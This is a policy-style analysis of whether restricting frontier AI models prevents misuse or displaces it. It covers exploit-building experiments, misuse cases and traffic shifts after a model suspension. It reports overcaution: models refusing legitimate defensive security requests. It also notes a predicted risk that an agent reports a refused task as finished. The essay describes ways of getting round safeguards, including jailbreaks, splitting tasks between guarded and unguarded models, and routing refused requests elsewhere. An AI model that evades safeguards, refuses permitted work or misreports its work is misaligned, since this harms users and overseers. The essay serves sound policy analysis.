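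Members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws during the head start, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used the time to fix 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase both to more capable models and to much better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports.

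Mozilla had the advantage of controlling the code, the repairs and the updates. The figure of 10,000 covers flaws that Glasswing's members found, whether or not they were repaired. When an outsider reports a flaw, the software's maintainer must still confirm it, write a repair and check that the repair breaks nothing. In April, at the start of the project, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. If an attacker's open-weight model finds a flaw that a maintainer knows about but hasn't repaired, the head start hasn't protected that program's users.

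### Published fixes as a guide for attackers

Open-source developers often publish a repair in their code before users receive it in an update, and an attacker can study the change to find the flaw and exploit it before users update. Security researchers call the time between the repair's publication and the update the patch gap. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox repairs.

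*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of whether an open-weight model could do similar work. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the team at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public at the time of release. The model worked in an offline test environment for up to 48 hours per version.

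It compromised all six, each time producing a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October release.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building the test environment. They spent around $100,000 more on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, none of which succeeded. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

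The experiment matters to the head-start argument because a published repair protects users only after it reaches them. A defender who uses a restricted model to find hundreds of flaws will also publish hundreds of repairs for attackers to study. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

### Whether open-weight models make restriction moot

Some writers conclude that restricting models is already pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wrote that open-weight models were already speeding up the work of expert hackers and that everyday hacking no longer required the best models.

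Uren's main example is a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the details. Uren believes the hacker could now get the same help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on his own machine. Uren wants governments to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans, and more on securing government and business systems. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* likewise treats private use of open-weight models as the more pressing danger.

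Uren's example supports a narrower conclusion than the one in his title. The hacker used closed models that anyone could buy, and Uren reports no test of Qwen 3.6 on the same attacks. If he is right about Qwen, restricting Mythos will not prevent ordinary break-ins. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit flaws that earlier models could not. Uren concedes that open-weight models were weaker at this, and that criminals could not simply ask them to run a fully automated campaign.

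He was right that the gap would close quickly, at least on AISI's networks. The Mythos-level model he pictured on everyone's desk is further off, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary desktop computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year. Criminals who can rent servers can use the larger models without waiting for smaller ones to catch up.

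Restricting a model can be worthwhile even if downloadable models catch up within months, because defenders' repairs last longer than the lead. A flaw that Mozilla fixed in April is still fixed now that attackers have stronger open-weight models. Restricted models also keep improving. By the time AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Mythos 5, approved defenders could use Mythos 5.2.

The delay gives people time to follow Uren's advice and secure their systems quickly. How much it helps depends on the software. Five months is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates every week, but may make no difference for a hospital device that nobody updates.

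## Whether restriction prevents misuse or moves it

When the most capable model is restricted, would-be attackers who can't get it still have other tools. Displacement happens when restricting one tool, place or method moves an activity to another. Uren's case against restriction relies on displacement, since he expects hackers to get much the same help from models they can download. But some people may not switch, and those who do may succeed less often, so how much harm a restriction prevents depends on both.

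### Putting displacement into a formula

Suppose N people would misuse a top model if they could get it. Each has a chance q₁ of succeeding, and each success does an amount of harm h₁. When the developer restricts the model, a share d of these people switch to a substitute, which gives them a chance q₂ of success and does harm h₂ per success. The rest give up. Then:

**harm averted = N(q₁h₁ − d·q₂h₂)**

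Inside the brackets, q₁h₁ is the expected harm from one person with the top model, and d·q₂h₂ is the expected harm from the same person after the restriction, allowing for the chance that they give up.

Here is an invented example. A thousand people want to misuse the model, each with a 10% chance of success, and every success does 100 units of harm. Without a restriction they do 10,000 units. With one, 60% of them switch to a substitute, and a success still does 100 units of harm. The outcome depends on how well the substitute works:

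| Chance of success with the substitute | Harm after restriction | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| 9% | 5,400 | 4,600 |
| 10% | 6,000 | 4,000 |

At 10%, the substitute matches the top model, so the restriction averts 4,000 units only because 400 people gave up instead of switching. As open-weight models catch up, the benefit of a restriction therefore depends increasingly on how many people give up.

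The value of q₁ depends on what the developer would otherwise have released. Someone misusing Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers, should succeed less often than someone misusing an unfiltered Mythos 5. So withholding a model altogether prevents less harm if the developer would otherwise have released it publicly with strong safeguards.

Averages can also make a restriction look better than it is. Suppose 100 of the thousand people are skilled and succeed 55% of the time with the top model, while the other 900 succeed 5% of the time, so the average is still 10%. All the skilled people switch, along with 500 of the others, so 60% still switch. If the substitute cuts everyone's success rate to two-fifths, the average falls to 4%, as before. But the restriction now averts 6,800 units instead of 7,600, because all the skilled people, who do the most damage, switch to the substitute.

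### What it takes for a restriction to backfire

A restriction can't increase total harm merely by moving misusers to a weaker model. At most all of them switch, so if each does no more harm than before, the total can't rise. In the example, the restriction would do net damage only if the expected harm from each person who switches rose from 10 units to more than 16.7. Something other than the model's lower capability would have to cause that increase.

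Restriction may move some misuse to places where developers can't monitor it. An attacker who switches from a developer's servers to a private copy of an open-weight model loses some ability but also escapes monitoring and bans, which, as UK AISI points out, depend on control over access.

The formula shows how good the monitoring would have to be for this to matter. If 60% of people switch to a substitute that would work 40% as well as the top model with neither monitored, they do 24% (0.6 × 0.4) of the damage that everyone could have done with an unmonitored top model. The restriction therefore backfires only if monitoring would have prevented more than 76% of that damage. If the substitute works 90% as well, the threshold falls to 46%.

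Those standards are hard to meet when the substitute is weak and get easier as it improves. A developer would struggle to show that it meets either, because some misuse escapes its detection. Many people who can't get a restricted model will also keep using the developer's public models, where monitoring continues.

Restrictions can also weaken defenders. When an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, which refused on safety grounds. According to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. The formula leaves out this harm. If safeguards slow a company's response to an attack, every attacker benefits, including those who never wanted the restricted model.

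Hugging Face found a substitute, so the refusal may have done little more than delay it. Defenders can also gain from a restriction when they are among those given access, as Mozilla was. Restriction could therefore help or hurt defence, depending on whether the developer approves the right defenders before they need help.

### Evidence from crime prevention

Police forces and city planners have long faced the objection that if they protect one car park, thieves will move to the next. The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers examined this objection in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009) by reviewing 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or riskier, an approach that includes better locks, lighting and cameras.

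The evaluations yielded 574 observations that could have shown displacement. Guerette and Bowers found it in 26% of them. In 27% they found the opposite, a spread of benefits, in which crime also fell outside the project's target. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved elsewhere with the crime the project had prevented. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

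The 26% is the share of observations that showed some displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it is not an estimate of d. But the review undermines the assumption that offenders always move and cancel out the benefit. Many crimes depend on a convenient opportunity, and some people don't look for another when it disappears.

Restriction probably prevents casual misuse of AI rather than moving it elsewhere. Someone who idly asks a chatbot for malware and gets a refusal may not go on to rent a server and install GLM-5.2. Restriction is less likely to stop a professional hacker, who can switch models more easily than a burglar can learn the streets of a new district. If the hacker's software can call several models, switching may only require changing a setting. The substitute models also improve every few months.

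There are two other reasons for caution. First, the 13 studies cover movement between places, whereas restricting a model mainly leads people to switch tools. Second, the review is about crimes common enough to count. For a biological attack, the average offender matters much less than the rare one who is both capable and persistent, who is also the most likely to switch.

The spread of benefits has a clearer counterpart in AI. When an approved defender fixes a software flaw, the fix protects users whatever tool an attacker uses. The formula also leaves out this benefit, so it can understate what a restriction achieves in cybersecurity. Biology offers few equivalents, because nobody can update human immune systems as often as software.

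### What the substitute will help with

When people switch from a restricted model to another, the harm they cause depends on how capable the substitute is and which requests it refuses. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on both, The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

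CAISI, a centre within the US government's NIST, tested GLM-5.2 on 30 cyber requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit step by step without openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

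GLM-5.2 has safeguards, but they respond mainly to what the user admits to, and an attacker has no reason to admit anything. Exploit work is dual use, so complying is not a fault in itself. But Z.ai can't vet people who run the model privately, and they can also remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The same assessment gives a rough idea of how much ability an attacker would lose by switching. One benchmark asks models to build exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and counts how far they get. The other sets difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI switched off the closed models' outside filters for these tests:

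| Model | Exploit-building score | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GLM-5.2 scored 37% as high as Mythos Preview on exploits and 60% as high on puzzles. These ratios can't stand in for q₂/q₁, because benchmark points don't measure successful crimes, and a criminal who needs only one working attack can try repeatedly. But they suggest that in summer 2026 the substitute was much less capable than the restricted model, particularly at writing exploits.

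The next version, GLM-5.3, was a better substitute. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was evaluating a competitor's model, but CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 make the result easy to believe.

### Which models malicious users choose

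Developers see some of what their malicious users do. The most detailed published account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, surveillance and weapons development. The people behind them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos among these cases, except in one distillation campaign.

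Fable's absence from Anthropic's cases is limited evidence that the safeguards worked. Fable was available for less than three of the nine months covered, and Mythos was never open to the public. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable or new, so they are not a representative sample. Fable's absence could mean that its classifiers worked, that criminals were satisfied with the tools they already had, or that Anthropic failed to detect its misuse.

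The cases do show how much people could do without the most capable models, so restricting Mythos would have prevented little of this misuse. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14. An extortion group broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says the hackers in its cases used familiar methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and attacks on unpatched equipment.

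*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines a larger dataset of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of them (560) used Claude in developing malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

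Users who switch to a substitute model lose more ability on some tasks than on others. Plenty of models can write or disguise a malicious script, but working through a live network takes a long sequence of decisions, and GLM-5.2 was furthest behind on AISI's long simulated attacks. Restricting a strong model should therefore hinder the rarer, riskier users who want to break into networks more than the majority who want help with code.

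Riskier users may become more common. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second, although they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that an account holder's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. If skill is also only weakly related to actual harm, experts cause a smaller share of the harm than in the invented example, and deterring less skilled people prevents more of it. However, the score measures how concerning the activity looked to Anthropic, and it includes potential as well as observed impact.

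A Russian-speaking hacker who had previously extorted hotel-booking and financial technology companies attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The hacker tried more than a dozen routes and failed at all of them. This effort makes sense only if the hacker believed that the unreleased model would be noticeably better than the ones already available.

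### What they do after a refusal or a ban

The clearest example of restrictions moving a user to weaker models involves bird flu research. Over several weeks in the spring of 2026, a researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its services exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about risky experiments on the virus. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among the company's weakest. Anthropic judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

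In the formula's terms, this user switched to a much less useful substitute. That judgement is Anthropic's own, and the research seems to have continued. A restriction that works this way slows people down and makes their work worse without stopping it.

In another case, the substitute was a competitor's model. A platform outside Anthropic's supported regions gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, some of whom were working to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not say that any of them intended harm. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent another company's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and helped take down the network that had carried the traffic, but the operator regained access within days.

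After the ban, the developer routed the platform's biology requests to more permissive models and kept using Claude for programming. Claude also continued to help edit the scientists' research papers. The restriction moved only the sensitive work to other models, and the ban had little lasting effect on where the work was done.

Other banned users also came back. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. Anthropic began investigating fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics after OpenAI tipped it off about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's platform. Users who take this trouble probably find Claude more useful than the models they could download, which suggests that the capability gap still matters to them. But they may also return out of habit, or because somebody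 else is paying. The activist who attacked political parties, for example, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access.

Z.ai's conduct shows how one developer's safeguards can shift activity to another developer's models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company (called Zhipu in China) tried to collect Fable's answers on hacking, but gave up when Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Z.ai employees then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They collected answers from the other developer's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

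If this account is right, Fable's safeguards protected Fable but did not prevent the extraction. The other developer's top model may have been nearly as good a source, in which case d was 100% and q₂ was close to q₁. A restriction of this kind is only as effective as the safeguards on the most weakly guarded model of similar capability. Anthropic competes with both companies and has an interest in presenting its own safeguards as stronger.

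None of this gives a value for d. Guru and colleagues did not follow people after their bans, and they included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify. Anthropic can notice a banned user who returns if the new account resembles the old one, but it cannot tell from its records whether someone who left switched to a private copy of GLM-5.3 or gave up. It also cannot see people who never tried Claude because they expected a refusal.

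Estimating d would take evidence from outside any one developer. Investigators could use the tools left behind after break-ins to record which models attackers had used, and developers could compare records of users they had banned. Anthropic and OpenAI already share some information about individual cases. But a private model on an attacker's own machine may leave nothing for a victim to find.

### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

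So far the formula has assumed that people choose one model over another, but many people use several. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines misuse that combines a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. The misuser gives the strong model the parts of a task that are hard but look innocent, and the weak model the parts that are easy but plainly harmful. In the paper's tests, which included hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts, the combination succeeded much more often than either model alone.

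People can misuse a combination of models without the strong model ever producing anything harmful, so better refusals don't solve the problem. Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test combinations of models for misuse, as well as individual models.

A hacker who can't get Mythos can therefore substitute a combination of an open-weight model and the public tier of every closed model. In the invented example, if the open-weight model alone gave a 4% chance of success and the combination gave 7%, the restriction would avert 5,800 units instead of 7,600. The restriction would still help, but a researcher who measured only the open-weight model would overestimate the benefit, and the error would grow as public models improved.

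The experiments date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Anthropic's recent cases show people dividing work between models in similar ways, but don't measure what those people gained. The biology platform is the closest match, since it sent sensitive requests to a permissive model and the rest to Claude. In a dating-app fraud, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people while smaller models wrote short replies and edited pictures. The operators seem to have given each model the job it did best, and their prompts to Claude looked like ordinary role-play.

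Models can also be combined through training. Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model, which means training another model on its answers, can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when those answers contain little about either subject. General reasoning seems to carry over, but the original model's safeguards don't. Blocking only dangerous answers would therefore leave a rival with much of what it needs. For the same reason, a restricted model's public counterpart can help produce an open-weight substitute that later undermines the restriction.

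Some users need the strong model only while they build a system. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the country's intelligence service, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system uses a language model running on local machines to write a dossier on any phone number an official enters. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped him from using Claude to develop the system further but did not affect the copy that was already running.

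## Ordinary users who move to weaker or less protected models

Most people who lose access to a top model never meant to misuse it. They have a program to finish or a report to write, so they use something else. Many had to do so after 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to comply with a US export-control order that followed a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, and access resumed on 1 July.

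The suspension works as a natural experiment because users didn't control it, so researchers can see what people do when the top tier disappears. Its serious flaw is the lack of a good comparison group. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order covered only foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, but Anthropic cut off everyone. American users would have made a good comparison group if they had kept access. Users had also had Fable for less than four days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Because Mythos was never open to the public, public traffic figures mainly reflect the loss of Fable.

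### Where the traffic went in June

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between more than 400 models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens there in the last week of June, more than twice as many as in late May and 78% more than US models. It attributes the increase to both the suspension and rising fees. The 25 trillion appears to cover OpenRouter's customers worldwide, although the headline mentions only US firms.

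*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog study of the suspension, blames the suspension more directly. *Quantitative Analysis* counts prompt tokens, meaning the text that users send, and concludes that Z.ai's GLM models took most of what Anthropic lost. The last column below adds up its figures for DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai:

| Week | All prompt tokens | Anthropic | GLM | Five Chinese companies |
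|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 June | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 June | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 June | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell while GLM's rose, but the Chinese companies' combined share hardly moved, so GLM could have gained much of its traffic from other Chinese models. Anthropic's peak of 20.7% also came in the week it launched Fable. Compared with the week before the launch, its share was only 1.5 points lower, and its volume had grown by more than a fifth.

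The percentages need correcting. GLM's 0% leaves out the previous version, GLM-5.1, which handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, according to the study's appendix. With that model included, GLM rose from about 1.3% in the week of the suspension to about 7% in the last week of June. The study also gives DeepSeek 28.9% of traffic in the first week of June, while OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Is Earning Agentic Token Share* puts it at nearly 20%. OpenRouter counts answers as well as prompts, which may explain part of the difference. But the shares of the eight companies in the study's table also add up to 99.8% that week, which leaves too little room for GLM-5.1, and to only 95.2% in the last week. Recalculating each week's shares among those eight companies alone reduces Anthropic's fall from 3.1 points to 2.2.

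Volumes give a better idea of how much Anthropic could have lost to Z.ai. Between the week of the suspension and the last week of June, GLM gained about 1.9 trillion weekly tokens and Anthropic lost about 0.3 trillion. Even if all of those tokens went to GLM, they would account for only a sixth of its growth. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7% share of the growing market, its loss was about 1 trillion weekly tokens, or half of GLM's gain.

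Anthropic's volume fell so little that many Fable users probably went back to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that still had Anthropic's safeguards.

### The launch, the prices and the earlier rise

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only days after the suspension began, and the daily traffic figures fit the launch better than the suspension. If developers who lost Fable on Friday 12 June had turned straight to Z.ai, its traffic should have risen by Monday, but GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens that day, fewer than usual. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on Tuesday, and traffic to GLM-5.1 jumped to 231 billion tokens that day and 345 billion the next. By Friday most of that traffic had moved to GLM-5.2.

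Launches often have this effect. Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, found that token use on OpenRouter surges when developers release new open models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, when Fable was available again. Traffic to Kimi models still more than quadrupled that month on Vercel's gateway, a service like OpenRouter, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

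The suspension may have made the GLM launch bigger. Z.ai advertised its model as one that nobody could suddenly withdraw, and its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday. Developers who had just lost Fable had a reason to try GLM, but the figures don't show how much of the traffic came from that and how much from ordinary curiosity about a strong new model.

Price was another reason to switch. According to Gordon, a million output tokens cost $3.48 on DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 on Fable 5. Such differences are normal. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same ability. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its AI work to GLM and Kimi because of rising fees. Its chief executive said on 27 June that this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half. Savings per task can be smaller than the price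 per token suggests. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 uses 16,000.

Chinese models had also been gaining for months. DeepSeek's share on OpenRouter doubled between January and June, mostly after it released V4 in April. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported on 23 November that Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row, so the streak began in about early May. Among US companies using OpenRouter, Chinese models first overtook American ones in March, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a Chinese-language news item.

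OpenRouter attracts people who like to change models. Its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) states that the data do not cover the whole market or traffic sent directly to a developer's own service, and that token counts do not measure users or spending. A company that bought Fable directly from Anthropic and then went back to Opus would not appear in the data.

Payment records, however, suggest that companies have added cheaper models without dropping Claude. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, tracks what its American customers buy. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. Only 5.8% of businesses that bought AI used platforms offering many models, which Ramp treats as a rough measure of demand for open and Chinese models. Of those businesses, 93.2% also paid Anthropic.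 But Ramp counts a firm as an Anthropic customer however little it spends, so a firm could have moved most of its work to other models and still be counted.

### After Fable came back

If the suspension had caused the shift, some of it should have reversed in July. Open-weight models instead kept growing on Vercel's gateway, as these shares of its tokens show:

| Period | Open-weight share | Fable 5 |
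|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Not yet released |
| June | 29% | Available for the first few days after launch |
| July | 36% | Available |
| 22 August | 62% | Available |

The April and June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and the August figure comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The August figure covers a single day, so it may overstate the monthly level. Constellation also reports that open-weight models handled about half of all tokens in the two months to 22 August.

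Anthropic's revenue suggests that the suspension had a small, temporary effect. The company's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, then returned to 65% in July. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that the limits on Fable hurt the company's revenue growth in June and that growth recovered afterward.

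Fable's early users are harder to trace. Daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension, but nine in ten teams using Fable in July had never used it before, so some early users had probably left or cut back. They may have found a substitute they liked, or may only have been trying out a new model in its first four days.

By then Fable had returned, under conditions that included a new safety filter and a promise to report malicious use, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6 Sol, which Willison (2026) put in the same class. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable accounted for only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month back, and blames the price. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Hammond that data retention rules had also held back adoption. This matters for tiering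 because records that help a developer catch attackers can drive away businesses with confidential data.

A longer suspension of an established model could do more damage because customers would have time to rebuild their systems around a substitute. Even a short suspension gives businesses a reason to keep a substitute ready, and *Quantitative Analysis* describes such backups as having become a necessity for companies that rely on AI. A business that sets up a Chinese open-weight model as a backup may then start using it for routine work because it is cheap. Token counts from June would not include that later use.

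### What users risk by switching

The suspension put ordinary users at some risk of poorer answers, weaker protection and less control over their data. Researchers have measured the difference in ability much better than any resulting harm.

Poorer answers matter little for many tasks. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, Tunguz calculates that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens go to models below the state of the art. The six models that carry most of the traffic deliver about 77% of the best models' performance, at 2.5% of Fable's price. People who had the choice mostly took the cheaper model, which suggests it was good enough for them. But some of them can't easily tell whether an answer is good enough. A programmer can run code to see if it works, but someone who asks about a drug interaction may have no way to check the answer.

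Some developers who posted on the forum Hacker News built working software with GLM-5.2 over a weekend for $20 and noticed nothing wrong. Others found that the model repeated the same steps, questioned its own conclusions and added tasks they hadn't asked for. Neither group compared GLM with Fable on the same work, so their reports don't show how much anyone lost by switching.

Weaker protection is a more complicated risk because some safeguards protect users and others protect people from them. SaferAI and CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 would help someone do harm. A law-abiding accountant needs a model that ignores hostile instructions hidden in an invoice and doesn't delete her files by mistake. A model that refuses few hacking requests could be good or bad at either, so refusal rates can't show whether she is less safe.

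A company that runs an open-weight model itself also takes over work that the developer used to do, such as deciding whether to filter answers, watching for stolen accounts and installing new versions. The risk therefore depends on the company as well as the model, since a bank may do this work well, while a small firm that downloads a model to save money may do none of it.

Where the data goes depends on who runs the model, not who trained it. A hospital can run GLM on its own computers and send nothing to China, but a business that pays DeepSeek directly sends it every prompt. Some American companies were already paying DeepSeek before the suspension, as WinBuzzer's *DeepSeek Leads Ramp Trending Software List as Firms Weigh Cheaper AI* (2026) reported on 8 June, so Fable's withdrawal can't have been their reason. The Decoder reports that Kharazian warned of security and competitive risks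 from sending data directly to DeepSeek, and doubted that the trend would last. Neither report describes a case in which DeepSeek misused an American customer's data.

Shinichi Takayanagi of Boston Consulting Group told KrASIA that cheap open models could also do harm less directly, by forcing US developers to lower their prices and leaving them with less money for safety. That is possible, but by July price competition had not yet reached the part of the market that earns Anthropic the most. The company was still collecting 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway that month, at 4.4 times its competitors' average price per token.

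### Defenders whose requests models refuse

Security professionals have a stronger reason to switch than most users, because they often need help with the things that safeguards block. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused such help, using 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defended working computer systems against professional hackers. Every request therefore had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them.

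Refusals were most common in some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an intrusion | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused students who explained that they were defenders more often than those who didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). When a request both used attack vocabulary and claimed authorisation, the models refused half the time.

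Students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something risky, which would produce the same pattern. Campbell and colleagues therefore reworded the refused requests without the claims, and the refusal rate on those tasks dropped from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a model may accept a request on the second attempt after refusing it on the first. But the result makes sense if models have learned that attackers often pretend to be security researchers.

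Individual words only partly explained which requests were refused. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from the overall meaning of a request and another to predict them from attack words and claims of authorisation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.83 and the second 0.57. Models tended to refuse requests that resembled harmful ones, even without an obvious trigger word. Defenders can't avoid these refusals by choosing words more carefully, because their work itself resembles an attack.

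The study supports the idea that refusals push defenders towards open-weight models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. These rates include vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as well as flat refusals. A student who switched from Claude to Llama could have expected about a third as many refusals. However, all three models date from 2024, and developers have changed their safeguards repeatedly since then, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

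Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 when a hosted model refused to analyse its attack logs. A company that runs the model itself can also keep its logs private. This one well-known case doesn't establish how often incident responders switch models or how much time they lose to refusals.

Refusals could do more harm when defence is automated. A person who is refused can rephrase the request or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an AI agent might fail without anyone noticing and report the task as finished. Operators would naturally tell such an agent that it is authorised to defend the system, yet in the competition, statements of that kind were associated with more refusals. The study's data come from people asking single questions, so the warning about agents is still a prediction.

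Researchers disagree about what models should do instead. Campbell and colleagues want them to consider the user's intent and authorisation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models ignore what users say about themselves and judge the technical content of the request. Models would weigh how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex the attack is, how much the answer would help defence, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

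Under that approach, instructions for closing an unused network port should pass easily, because defenders need them constantly and attackers gain little from them. A working exploit for an unpatched hospital system is a harder case, because both defenders and attackers can use it. Judging content can remove many needless refusals, but here the developer still has to verify the user, and a freelancer who can't get approval has the most reason to download a model instead.

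### Free and low-price users

People who pay little often get a smaller model, usually because large ones cost more to run. In July 2026 Anthropic offered Fable on its paid plans, and Willison quotes its rule that subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that they had to pay extra or use another model. A subscriber can therefore move to a weaker model midweek even when no safeguard is involved.

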